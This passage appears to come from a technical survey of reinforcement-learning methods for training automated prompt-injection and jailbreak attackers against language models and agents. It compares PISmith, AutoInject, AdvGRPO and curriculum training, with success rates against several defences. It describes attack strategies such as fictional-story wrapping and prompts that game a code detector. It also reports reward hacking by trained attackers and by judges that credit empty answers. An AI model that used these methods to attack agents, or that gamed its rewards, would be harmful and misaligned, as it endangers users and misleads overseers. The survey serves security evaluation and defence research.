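The low rates are an incomplete measure of the defence's strength. On the test cases, the attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B with Heads of Security at medium effort succeeded against that model 2.6% of the time, while the attacker trained against the SecAlign version did best, at 10.0%. Shilov and colleagues think the first attacker had too little reward to learn from. At low effort, where direct training had produced far more successes, an attacker trained on the defended model did best, at 36%.

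Yin and colleagues suggest in *PISmith* that an undefended and a strongly defended model may push the attacker in different directions. This can happen even when some prompts work on both, if the hard model ignores the patterns that work best on the easy one. For joint training to succeed, some attacks must work on both models, and the attacker must find them before it settles on a pattern that works only on the easy model.

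Success depends on more than the hard target. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, Shilov and colleagues' attacker reached 36% on the InjecAgent test, while Yin and colleagues' attacker scored 0% on AgentDyn. Yin and colleagues used harder tasks, a smaller attacker and a different easy target, any of which could have kept the attacker from finding a prompt that beat both models.

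## Exploring longer and learning more from rare successes: PISmith

RL-Hammer only works if some attacks succeed on both the easy model and the target, and a tester can't be sure of finding such a pair. *PISmith*, released in March 2026, keeps the single target and the pass-or-fail reward but changes the learning algorithm. Yin and colleagues argue that plain GRPO makes poor use of the few successes a strong defence allows, because the attacker starts copying them before it has explored enough and learns too little from each one. These two problems call for opposite changes, so fixing one could easily make the other worse.

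### How a lucky success ends the search

The first complaint concerns entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker is about the next word-piece it will write:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over all possible word-pieces, and p is the probability that the attacker gives each one. If four word-pieces are equally likely, H is about 1.39. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, H is about 0.17.

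When one of the attacker's prompts happens to succeed, GRPO makes its wording more probable. The next prompts then resemble it, so they are less likely to find a different weakness, and any further successes reinforce the same wording. Yin and colleagues call this loss of variety entropy collapse. Eventually, the attempts in a group are so similar that they all succeed or all fail, and the group is no longer informative. *Targeted Exploration via Unified Entropy Control for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same problem in reasoning tasks and points out that GRPO has no mechanism for raising or lowering entropy.

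The other complaint is that failures outweigh successes in training, even though a success exposes an actual weakness, while a failure shows that one phrasing did not work and gives little idea of what would. With one success in a group of eight, however, the success has an advantage of +2.65 and the seven failures have −0.38 each, so the failures together weigh as much as the success. If a phrase appears in all eight prompts, the pushes on it roughly cancel, and the attacker learns mainly from whatever was different about the successful prompt, which seems a sensible way to assign credit. The case for giving successes extra weight therefore rests more on Yin and colleagues' experiments than on the argument that failures outweigh them.

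### Why the KL penalty does not keep the attacker exploring

The ordinary KL penalty already contains an entropy term:

KL(attacker, reference) = −H(attacker) + H(attacker, reference)

The first term lowers the penalty when the attacker's writing is more varied. The second term, the cross-entropy, raises the penalty when the attacker writes text to which the reference model assigns a low probability.

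Suppose the reference opens a message in one ordinary way 98% of the time and in each of two unusual ways 1% of the time. An attacker that always uses the ordinary opening has zero entropy but a penalty of only 0.02. An attacker that uses all three equally often has much higher entropy and a penalty of about 2.0. The penalty therefore favours the repetitive attacker, because it repeats the opening that the reference uses most often.

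Yin and colleagues object to the cross-entropy term because the reference is a general-purpose model that contains no information about effective attacks, and an attacker has to move far from it to find them. PISmith drops the cross-entropy term and keeps only the entropy term.

Results from reasoning tasks are more favorable to the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that a small KL penalty helped prevent entropy collapse. A theoretical paper, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), suggests that the penalty preserves useful variety when the starting model is already capable but holds back learning when it is weak, which would reconcile the two views. An untrained attacker that almost never beats its target surely counts as weak.

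### A bonus for variety, with a cap

PISmith adds an entropy bonus to the training objective. Its weight depends on the average reward r̄, which under a pass-or-fail judge is the share of attempts that succeed. Below a threshold τ, the weight is

β(r̄) = β_base + (β_max − β_base) × (τ − r̄) / τ

At or above the threshold, it is β_base. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.) The bonus has its maximum weight when nothing succeeds and shrinks as successes become common, so the attacker can concentrate on what works.

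The bonus switches off whenever entropy reaches a cap. Without the cap, the bonus would be the only influence on the attacker in groups where every attempt fails, and it would push all word-pieces towards being equally likely, soon turning the prompts into gibberish. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) describes a milder form of this problem in reasoning tasks, where entropy bonuses often made training unstable and rewards fell as entropy rose.

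PISmith adds the entropy bonus after dividing by the standard deviation, so the bonus's weight limits its influence, unlike the weight on a fluency or format bonus.

### Making a rare success count for more

PISmith then multiplies the advantage of each successful attempt, leaving the failures as they were. Below the threshold, the multiplier is

γ(r̄) = 1 + (γ_max − 1) × (τ − r̄) / τ

Above the threshold, the multiplier is 1, which gives ordinary GRPO. The table illustrates this scheme for a group of eight, assuming a threshold of 0.5 and a maximum multiplier of 5.

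| Successes in the group | Multiplier | Advantage of each success in GRPO | After weighting | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none to weight | none to weight | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | +2.65 | +10.58 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 3 | +1.73 | +5.20 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 2 | +1.29 | +2.58 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

A lone success among eight attempts now counts four times as much as before, and four times as much as the seven failures put together. Wording that appears in both the success and the failures therefore no longer cancels out. The attacker becomes more likely to repeat everything in the successful prompt, including this shared wording, and this kind of copying leads to entropy collapse.

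The multiplier also magnifies the judge's mistakes. To check the judge, GPT-4o-mini, two people labelled 200 responses. Their labels matched the judge's on 196, and in the other four the judge had counted a failed attack as a success. Yin and colleagues treat 2% as an upper bound on the false-positive rate. But the sample included successful attacks as well as failed ones, so the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes could be higher than 2%. These errors matter most early in training, when real successes are rare.

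### From 5% to 87% on Meta-SecAlign-8B

The main test used Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Wen and colleagues had also attacked. During training, plain GRPO's average reward stayed near zero and its entropy collapsed. PISmith's reward rose steadily, and its entropy did not collapse.

Yin and colleagues trained each attacker on 100 cases from one question-answering benchmark and tested it on 13 benchmarks, which also covered search results and long documents. The planted instructions told the model, for example, to advertise a product or report a false server failure. The table gives single-attempt success rates averaged over the 13 benchmarks, including rates for PISmith with one of its two parts removed.

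| Attacker | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| Multiplier without entropy bonus | 9% |
| GRPO with DAPO's filtering | 14% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| GRPO with EPO's entropy control | 50% |
| Entropy bonus without multiplier | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

The multiplier barely helps alone but adds 30 points when combined with the entropy bonus. This fits the worry about copying, since extra weight on a successful attack helps only if something else keeps the attacker from just repeating it. Dropping the KL penalty probably explains little of the gain, because the version with only the multiplier appears to have had no such penalty either.

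For comparison, Yin and colleagues adapted EPO and DAPO from other areas of language-model training. EPO keeps entropy steady, and they attribute its lower score to the lack of a bonus that adapts to the reward. But in their ablation, the adaptive bonus alone beats EPO by only seven points, so most of PISmith's lead seems to come from the multiplier. DAPO discards groups in which all attempts got the same reward. Against a strong defence, this removes almost all the early groups and leaves very few updates. PISmith keeps these groups. They give no information about which prompts work, but the entropy bonus still applies to them.

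Plain GRPO's results also show signs of the collapse. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once in about 40% of cases, but GRPO's ASR@10 was only 13%. Its successes were concentrated in relatively few cases, which would happen if the ten prompts for each case were much alike. Large differences in difficulty between cases would have a similar effect, so this evidence is suggestive at best. PISmith's ASR@10 rounded to 100%.

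The two largest gaps between PISmith and RL-Hammer were on long-document benchmarks. PISmith succeeded on 87% of attempts and RL-Hammer on 6% when the task was to find a passage in a long text. When the user asked a question and wanted only the answer, PISmith succeeded on 61% and RL-Hammer on 1%. All the trained attackers worked from the same written instructions, which included a suggested line of attack. That suggestion may have raised every rate in the table, but it can't explain the differences between them.

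PISmith is sensitive to its settings. Doubling the maximum multiplier cut the average success rate from 87% to 20%, apparently because the attacker overfitted to a handful of successes. Raising or lowering the entropy cap reduced the success rate by about ten percentage points. Yin and colleagues used the same settings in all their main experiments rather than tuning them to each target. Still, an evaluator who chose the larger multiplier would have reported Meta-SecAlign-8B as a fairly strong defence.

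The choice of training cases also affects the results. When Yin and colleagues trained on 300 cases from three benchmarks, the single-attempt success rate rose from 87% to 99%.

### Results on agents

On InjecAgent, the benchmark that RL-Hammer used, PISmith improved most over plain GRPO on the targets where plain GRPO did worst, again measured by single-attempt success rate.

| Target | Plain GRPO | RL-Hammer | PISmith |
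|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 61% | 95% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5-nano | 11% | 86% | 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 6% | 98% | 99% |

With PISmith, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-nano are five points apart, but an evaluator using plain GRPO would have thought GPT-5-nano far safer. RL-Hammer, which also trains on a second, easier target, comes close to PISmith on all four, so PISmith's advantage over it is much smaller here than on the 13 text benchmarks.

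AgentDojo is harder, partly because the agent must also fill in valid details, such as the correct recipient for a payment. An attacker trained only on AgentDojo's workplace tasks succeeded on 24% of attempts against GPT-5-nano. After Yin and colleagues added GitHub tasks from AgentDyn to its training, its success rate on AgentDojo rose to 52%. The attacker still failed on almost half of its attempts, but the 24% figure had understated what the same method could do.

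### Must a robust defence be less useful?

Yin and colleagues also tested seven other defences, all protecting the small open model Qwen3-4B. Some add warnings or remove suspicious text, and others use a separate detector to block documents that seem to contain planted instructions. The table compares a fixed attack, which combines several known tricks, with a trained PISmith attacker. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks the system completes when it is not under attack.

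| Defence | Usefulness | Fixed attack | PISmith, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 85% | 92% |
| Sandwich | 74% | 76% | 91% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Instructional | 73% | 83% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 22% | 82% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 25% | 89% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 49% |
| DataSentinel | 55% | 12% | 52% |

No defence in the table is both useful and robust, which Yin and colleagues describe as a fundamental tension. But a less useful defence isn't always much more robust. PromptGuard loses eight points of usefulness and lowers PISmith's success by only three, while DataFilter is both more useful and slightly more robust than DataSentinel.

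DataSentinel's 52% also averages two very different situations. On one set of short questions, it left usefulness at 98%, and PISmith succeeded 91% of the time. On a task that requires finding a passage in a long text, usefulness fell from 100% to 8% and PISmith's success fell from 76% to 2%. The system resisted attack there mostly by failing to do the task, which would make any attacker's reward sparse without making the model better at ignoring planted instructions.

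A later defence suggests that the tension is not inevitable. In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on inputs containing planted instructions. A frozen copy of the model was given the same inputs without those instructions and scored each word-piece of the trained model's answers. Earlier training methods had scored or ranked whole answers, which gives unclear feedback when a model does both the user's task and the attacker's. The researchers then trained a separate PISmith attacker against each version of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

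| Version of the model | Average usefulness | PISmith, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 88.1% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 88.5% | 94.0% |
| Defence trained with GRPO | 83.1% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 88.1% | 9.0% |

SecOPD has by far the lowest attack success rate, 9%, and loses no usefulness on average. But that rate comes from one attacker on one text benchmark. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues tested the SecOPD model in AgentDyn with an attacker they had trained only on a series of other models, and the attacker reached an ASR@10 of 87.1%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, and SecOPD may protect agents less well than text tasks. The PISmith attacker may also have had too few successes to learn what the later attacker learned.

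### When there is nothing to multiply

The first row of the multiplier table shows PISmith's limit. When every attempt in a group fails, the multiplier is at its maximum, but there is no success to apply it to. The entropy bonus can still change the attacker, but only by making its wording more random, without favoring more promising attacks. The bonus stops once entropy reaches the cap, so an untrained attacker whose entropy is already above the cap would not change at all until it found a success. This is presumably close to what happened when Yin and colleagues later trained PISmith directly against two GPT-5.6 models and made no progress.

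Other refinements to the algorithm have the same limit. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a path-finding puzzle that the starting model never solved. None of them learned anything, even though the two that estimated the value of intermediate steps ran for about five times as long as the others. On an easier version, which the model sometimes solved from the start, all four succeeded.

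Outside researchers have hit this limit on much smaller targets than GPT-5.6. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) ran PISmith's released code against several open models of 12 to 30 billion parameters, protected by various prompt-injection defences. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at exactly zero throughout training. They did not count the failed runs as evidence of robustness, and they claim only that their own defence resists fixed attacks.

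## Graded scores in place of pass or fail: AutoInject, AdvGRPO and multi-turn attackers

PISmith treats all failed attempts alike. Some failures are presumably closer to success than others, and a finer score could show which. Auto-RT gets such a score from a weakened copy of the target, but outside testers can rarely make such a copy. They can instead use a language model or a safety classifier to grade each attempt. This works with any target, but whatever the attacker learns before its first success depends on the grader's scores.

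### Ranking attempts that all fail

*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, ICML 2026) describes AutoInject, a prompt-injection attacker from ETH Zürich. Jailbreak methods such as GCG already have a finer score than pass or fail. They edit a prompt to raise the probability that the target starts its answer by agreeing, and almost every edit changes that probability slightly.

Chen and colleagues argue that an agent's willingness to comply is a weak guide to whether an injection works, because the agent has to call a particular tool with exactly the right details. An agent that agrees to send an email but gets the address wrong has not carried out the attack. In their tests on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of cases and AutoInject in 42.5%. However, the two methods differ in much more than what they optimise, and TAP, which was also designed for jailbreaks, reached 36.6%.

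AutoInject keeps the best attack it has found so far as a reference. For each new candidate, a second language model reads the attacker's goal, the user's task and both attacks, and decides which attack is more likely to work. The score is the probability this model gives to the candidate being the better one:

r_pref = P(candidate is better than the best so far)

Eight failed attempts might score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7, so GRPO can learn from the differences between them. The total reward is a weighted sum of this comparison score, whether the attack succeeded and, if the tester can observe it, whether the agent completed the user's task. The weight on the comparison score falls during training.

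The comparing model doesn't receive the target's response, so when every attempt in a group fails, its scores are only predictions from the wording and add no information about this particular target. As with a fluency bonus, giving these predictions a small weight would not limit their influence in such a group. The reward for completing the user's task can also favor an injection that the agent ignores over a failed attack that at least distracted the agent, because the ignored injection leaves the user's task undisturbed.

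The success of some AutoInject attacks is hard to predict from their wording. AutoInject found a family of nearly nonsensical phrases, one of which worked in 70 of 949 cases against Gemini-2.5-Flash. A model judging attacks by plausibility would probably have ranked such a phrase low. Chen and colleagues suspect that the phrases came from examples in the attacker's instructions.

### How much the comparison helps

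The table gives success rates on AgentDojo. The random search uses the same score and number of attempts as AutoInject, but it changes words at random instead of training an attacker.

| Target | Best fixed template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
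| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

AutoInject trains separately on each case and can query the target up to 260 times, while a template is a fixed text. Random search is therefore the fairer comparison. AutoInject beats it by only a few points on three of the targets, but more than doubles random search's success rate on GPT-5-nano, the hardest target.

Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded in seven of 32 cases (21.88%), which Chen and colleagues chose as the hardest in the benchmark. Five of the six templates never succeeded, and the other succeeded once. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for AutoInject runs from about 11% to 39%. The agent completed only 37.5% of the users' tasks in these cases even without an attack, so some injections may have failed because it couldn't carry them out. RL-Hammer reached 99% against the same model, but on InjecAgent, where the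 attacker's task is much simpler.

Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using only AgentDojo's banking tasks, which are easier to attack than the full set.

| Version | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The comparison adds less than three points on the easy target and almost 12 on the hard one. It does little without training, so its value lies mainly in the signal it gives the attacker during training. Because training on a case stops once an attack succeeds without disrupting the user's task, much of the gain probably comes from cases where the comparison led the attacker to its first success. An outside model's guesses can evidently help even though they don't measure how the target responded.

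Claude Haiku 4.5 also resisted by consistently asking for clarification before acting. AgentDojo handles this badly because it is designed for agents that act at once. Chen and colleagues suggest that training agents to ask before sensitive actions could be an effective defence.

### Grading what the target wrote

AdvGRPO, the jailbreak attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, gets its finer score from the target's answer. A judge, GPT-4.1, gives the answer three marks from 0 to 10: a for how closely it addresses the harmful request, c for how harmful its content is, and d for how detailed it is. The attack score is

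a(c + d) / 200

An answer with full marks scores 1. Multiplying the marks keeps an attacker from earning reward by getting long, off-topic answers. Such an answer might get a = 0, c = 0 and d = 10, and would then score 0, whereas averaging the marks would give 0.33.

This protection makes the score less informative near the bottom of the scale. An answer that gets 1 on every mark scores 0.01, whereas averaging the marks would give 0.1. Most refusals therefore still score close to zero.

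The formula also adds harm and detail, so an answer can score points with only one of them. A thorough but harmless answer on the right subject could get a = 10, c = 0 and d = 10, for a score of 0.5. If the judge marks a leniently, an attacker could earn half the maximum reward by getting the target to explain how to prevent the crime in question.

The judge gives a second score to the attacker's prompt. It adds the marks for coherence and for following the assigned strategy, then multiplies the sum by a mark for faithfulness to the original request. An attacker that drifts towards an easier request therefore scores almost nothing, however fluent its prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues also set this score to zero when the attacker seems to be answering the harmful request itself, a failure they call common in conversations.

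### Why the scores need separate scaling

AdvGRPO divides each score by its own spread within the group before adding them, following GDPO. A small example shows what this changes. Suppose four prompts get these scores:

| Prompt | Attack score | Prompt score | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage with separate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.3 | −0.89 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | +1.00 | +0.42 |
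| C | 0 | 0.3 | −1.10 | −1.58 |
| D | 0 | 0.7 | +1.00 | +0.42 |

Only prompt A had any effect on the target. The plain sum still pushes the attacker away from it, because the prompt scores vary far more than the attack scores. Scaling the two scores separately and weighting them equally reinforces A the most of the four prompts. AdvGRPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch, which doesn't change their order. However, if the 0.04 was only noise in the judge's scores, separate scaling makes that noise the largest influence on the update.

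### What AdvGRPO achieved

Training had a large effect on success against GPT-4.1. The table gives results on HarmBench requests, with up to five turns in a conversation.

| Attacker | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single prompt | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, single prompt | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, single prompt | 0.5% | 71.0% |

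The reward was never sparse for the first three attackers, which succeeded at least 29% of the time before training. The reasoning attacker initially succeeded only 0.5% of the time, largely because of its own safety training. It often identified the task as adversarial and censored itself before writing a usable prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues added a third score, for the attacker's reasoning, which falls to zero when the attacker censors itself. That score rose after about ten training steps, and attacks began to succeed. A tester who saw only the initial success rate could easily have mistaken the attacker's refusals for GPT-4.1's.

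The ablations measure how safe the target became after training alongside the attacker, not how much the graded score helps an attacker. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, attacks succeeded 21.8% of the time against targets trained with the full method. The rate rose to 30.4% without separate scaling and to 32.1% when the attacker had no training before the joint runs. Alternating between the two models after every step instead of every ten changed the rate little, to 22.9%. These are averages of three runs, and the two highest figures have standard deviations of 15 and 17 points, so the apparent benefits of separate scaling and prior attacker training could be partly chance.

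Finer scores did not prevent mode collapse either. The trained attackers almost always wrapped the request in the same kind of fictional story. Adding an entropy bonus modelled on the one in PISmith varied the wording somewhat but cut the success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a slightly larger bonus made the prompts incoherent. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs a reward for trying different strategies, because choosing words more randomly mostly changes the wording.

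### When the reward comes at the end of a conversation

In a multi-turn attack, rewards are delayed as well as sparse. Suppose an attack takes five messages of 40 word-pieces each, and one conversation in a hundred succeeds. The attacker then needs about 500 replies from the target for each success, and a single reward is shared across all 200 word-pieces it chose. The decisive choice may have come in the second message, before the target had produced anything harmful.

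*There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) uses hierarchical reinforcement learning, which splits the attacker's task between two policies. The upper-level policy is given the final goal and the conversation so far, and chooses a strategy for the next message, such as a persona to adopt. The lower-level policy, which is not given the final goal, writes the message one token at a time.

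After each exchange, Llama Guard estimates the probability that the target's reply is unsafe. The reward is that probability minus the same estimate for the attacker's own message, so the attacker does best with innocent-looking messages that draw harmful replies. The upper level also has a critic, which learns to predict how much reward the rest of the conversation will bring. The value of a strategy is

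harm(reply) − harm(message) + γ × predicted future value

As in potential-based shaping, γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the critic assigns the new state of the conversation a value of 0.8, a strategy that produced a harmless exchange still gets a credit of 0.72. The upper level can therefore learn to prepare an attack over several turns. But the critic can learn to predict harm only if some replies in its training score above zero, so it would not help against a target whose replies all score zero.

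To train the lower level, Belaire and colleagues estimate which words mattered. They score the exchange in full and again with one token hidden, and credit that token with the difference. Hiding one word may not change the score if another conveys the same hostile meaning, so they also hide words in pairs.

This calculation keeps the target's original reply and measures how Llama Guard's scores change when it hides a word. Those changes may not reflect how the target would have answered without that word. Testing that would take many more queries, because the target would have to answer again for each hidden word.

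Belaire and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to test what each level contributes. They count an attack as a success if any reply within five turns is harmful, which differs from measuring success over ten separate attempts at the same case.

| Version | Success within five turns |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| Only the lower level trained | 47.0% |
| Only the upper level trained | 40.7% |
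| Lower level alone, with no strategy | 31.2% |
| No training | 2.1% |

Both levels matter, but the 75.2% seems to come from a target that saw only the latest message. When the target could see the whole conversation, as a real chatbot would, the success rate was 62.5%. Against GPT-5.4-mini with the whole conversation visible, it was 41.0%, twice the rate of the next best method. Most other methods fell to between 0% and 8%.

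More turns do not always help the attacker. Mohammedalamen and colleagues had the attacker rewrite its prompt over a fixed number of steps before starting over. Longer sequences increased success against both Llama models, reduced it against Qwen3-4B, and had almost no effect against Tiny-aya. They name dense rewards and long sequences as the main drivers of success. Their results support both claims for the two Llama models, but beyond those they support only the claim about dense rewards, and only for targets behind separate safety filters.

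Their other comparisons suggest that extra options and bonuses don't make up for the lack of a useful signal. Doubling the number of ways the attacker could rewrite a prompt made it less successful, probably because it had more to explore in the same number of attempts. A large bonus for reaching a similarity threshold didn't improve results on any target. Replacing PPO with a quite different learning algorithm made little difference.

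### A score that the attacker can game

An attacker trained on a score that stands in for success can learn to raise the score without succeeding. This problem is not limited to red-teaming. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools, compared two closely related DeepSeek models and found substantially more reward hacking in the one trained with reinforcement learning. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language-model judges often give credit to answers that contain no solution.

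The judge usually grades text that the target writes, but the attacker can ask for text that the judge will misread. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) saw this happen at NVIDIA in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, when they first trained separate attackers for single goals, with simple pattern-matching detectors as judges. One goal was to make the target write malicious software, but the detector only checked whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which often produced some code and earned the full reward. Other attackers repeated an example from their own instructions.

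Padmakumar and colleagues then trained one attacker on 15 goals at once. Another language model wrote five yes-or-no questions for each goal, which the judge used to score the target's answers. The attacker also received many different examples of each goal. The researchers found no significant examples of reward hacking, and they think the variety of instructions and judging criteria prevented it. This is plausible, because a trick that earns a high score on one set of questions is less likely to work on all 15. But they changed the number of goals, the type of judge and the instructions together, so it's unclear which change mattered.

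The success rates also leave some doubt about how much the attacker improved. On the goals used in training, measured with the same kind of questions used in training, its success rate rose from 34% to 85%. On six new goals, measured with pattern-matching detectors, it rose only from 21% to 29%. New goals are harder, which may explain most of the difference, but the same pattern would appear if the attacker had partly learned to score well with the question-based judge.

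The detectors made mistakes in both directions. Some attacks they counted as failures had produced code in a form the detector didn't recognise. For some of the new goals, the success rate was zero because the automatically written instructions had changed the goal so much that the detector was checking for something else. A faulty test can therefore produce a low success rate even when the attacker and the target are working normally.

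### Checking the judge

According to Liu and colleagues, a reward should distinguish stronger attacks from weaker ones, reflect something that really happened, and credit the attacker only for the goal it was given. Graded scores address only the first requirement. They may make the other two harder to meet, because a judge that gives partial credit has more chances to give it wrongly.

One of their safeguards checks the attacker's text. In some tests, the attacker has to present a given piece of personal data, such as a phone number, in a form that a privacy filter misses. It can cheat its way past the filter by leaving the number out or changing a digit, so the bank's system withholds the reward unless the exact value is present. Because a literal text match can reject valid disguises, Liu and colleagues compared several models as checkers. The best, a commercial model called Jev, wrongly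 accepted 2.5% of invalid attacks and wrongly rejected 3.0% of valid ones in a set of 800 cases.

Their other safeguard is to show the judge the specific goal and require it to refuse credit for unrelated violations, but it doesn't always do so. Liu and colleagues picked out 274 cases in which Opus 4.8 had credited a violation although its own explanation suggested that the attacker had missed its goal. One researcher reviewed them and confirmed that all 274 were false successes. Jev, as a second judge, rejected 223, or 81%. Because the researchers selected these cases for looking suspicious, the figures don't show how often Opus makes such mistakes.

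A stricter judge also rejects some real successes. On a broader set of recorded attacks, Jev accepted only 66.5% of the violations that Opus had counted. Some of the rest must have been Opus's errors, but if most were genuine, using Jev as a filter would remove up to a third of the attacker's successes.

Even so, the filter could be worth having when successes are rare. In the earlier example, ten out of eleven rewarded attempts are mistakes. If a second judge removed 81% of the mistakes and a third of the real successes, about three in four of the remaining rewarded attempts would still be mistakes. The attacker would have a cleaner signal but fewer successes to learn from. Liu and colleagues tested the alternative judges only on recorded attacks and test sets, so it is unknown whether an attacker trained with them would find more real weaknesses.

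Mohammedalamen and colleagues avoid language-model judges, citing research in which such judges did little better than chance on adversarial material. They count an attack as successful when the target's answer is similar enough to a reference answer and contains no words typical of a refusal. But the reference answers come from an older model without safety training, and some may be refusals. The researchers acknowledge that this can inflate their success rates.

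Belaire and colleagues compared four safety classifiers as the source of their attacker's reward. The attacker's success rate was 75.2% with the largest version of Llama Guard 3, 75.1% with a version one-eighth the size, 69.4% with Llama Guard 2 and 62.2% with Google's ShieldGemma. They conclude that better classifiers produce better attackers. But the two versions of Llama Guard 3 gave almost the same result despite their difference in size, so the classifier's family may matter more than its strength. If a Llama Guard model also judged the final tests, attackers trained on that family would have had an advantage unrelated to finding more harm. An evaluator can reduce this risk by training with one judge and testing with another, and by having people read a sample of the successes.

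## A sequence of increasingly robust targets: the 2026 curriculum experiments

Graded scores can guide an attacker before its first success, but how well they do so depends on how well the grader can tell which failures came close. Yin and colleagues, in *Climbing the Hill*, keep the pass-or-fail reward and change the target instead. They use a target curriculum, in which the attacker trains first against a model it can sometimes beat, then against increasingly robust models until it reaches the model under test. Wen and colleagues had tried a two-step version in 2025, but their attacker stopped earning reward when it moved from an easy Llama model to GPT-4o. The later experiments suggest that the step between the two models was too large.

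The hardest targets in the new experiments belong to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper model and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. All three look almost immune to known prompt injections. When OpenAI planted such attacks in the output of connectors, which link a model to outside services, the models scored between 0.999 and 1. Stronger attacks on search and function calling lowered the scores to between 0.897 and 0.946.

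### The AgentDyn benchmark

Yin and colleagues trained and tested their attackers on AgentDyn, a benchmark that Li, Wen and colleagues (*AgentDyn*, 2026) built because they thought existing benchmarks made some defences look more secure than they were. In AgentDojo, only 6 of the 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it reads, so a defence can look secure by holding the agent to its first plan. Every task in AgentDyn requires replanning. The agent also encounters legitimate instructions it has to follow, such as a request to log in before paying, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds. An average task takes 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo and one in InjecAgent.

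The benchmark has 60 user tasks and 28 planted tasks, divided among three settings. Li and colleagues paired every user task with every planted task in the same setting. Shopping and GitHub each have 20 user tasks and 9 planted ones, which makes 180 cases apiece, and daily life has 20 and 10, which makes 200. Many of the 560 cases share a user task or a planted task, which affects how to interpret a score of zero.

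AgentDyn comes with a fixed attack text, which succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B in 9.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their built-in attacks are weak against the latest models, which have probably seen similar texts in training. They designed the benchmark mainly to measure how useful agents remain under various defences. Anyone using it to measure security needs to supply a stronger attacker.

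### Testing the next target before training on it

Yin and colleagues start with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and train it at every stage with PISmith, their algorithm for learning from rare successes. Only the target changes between stages. They train on the 180 GitHub cases and run the final test on all 560.

After each stage, they freeze the attacker so that it stops learning, and count its successes against the next candidate target on the training cases. Training can go ahead if the attacker succeeds at least once; otherwise, they look for an easier candidate. When several candidates pass, they pick the most robust one, going straight to the final target if it passes. If no candidate passes, the procedure stops and reports failure.

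The test is a low-compute substitute for a condition based on the formula for informative groups. The condition is that, at the start of each stage, the average chance that a group is informative across the training cases must be at least some minimum τ. Yin and colleagues don't choose a value for τ. When successes are rare, the chance that a group is informative is roughly the group size times the chance that one attempt succeeds, so it is above zero whenever the attacker can succeed at all.

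The substitute is less reliable when the attacker always beats the next target. Such an attacker would pass the test, but all its groups would be uninformative. Picking the most robust candidate makes this unlikely.

### The choice of stepping stones

The table gives success rates on the full benchmark, with both GPT-5.6 models at medium reasoning effort.

| Target | Training | Single attempt | ASR@10 |
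|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | PISmith, directly on Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | PISmith, directly on Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | RL-Hammer | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, then Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
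| GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

RL-Hammer's joint reward also trained the attacker on an easier model, but it didn't help here, so an easy target is evidently not enough. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-nano are both far less robust than Luna, but starting with one gave an ASR@10 of 1.4% and starting with the other gave 87.5%.

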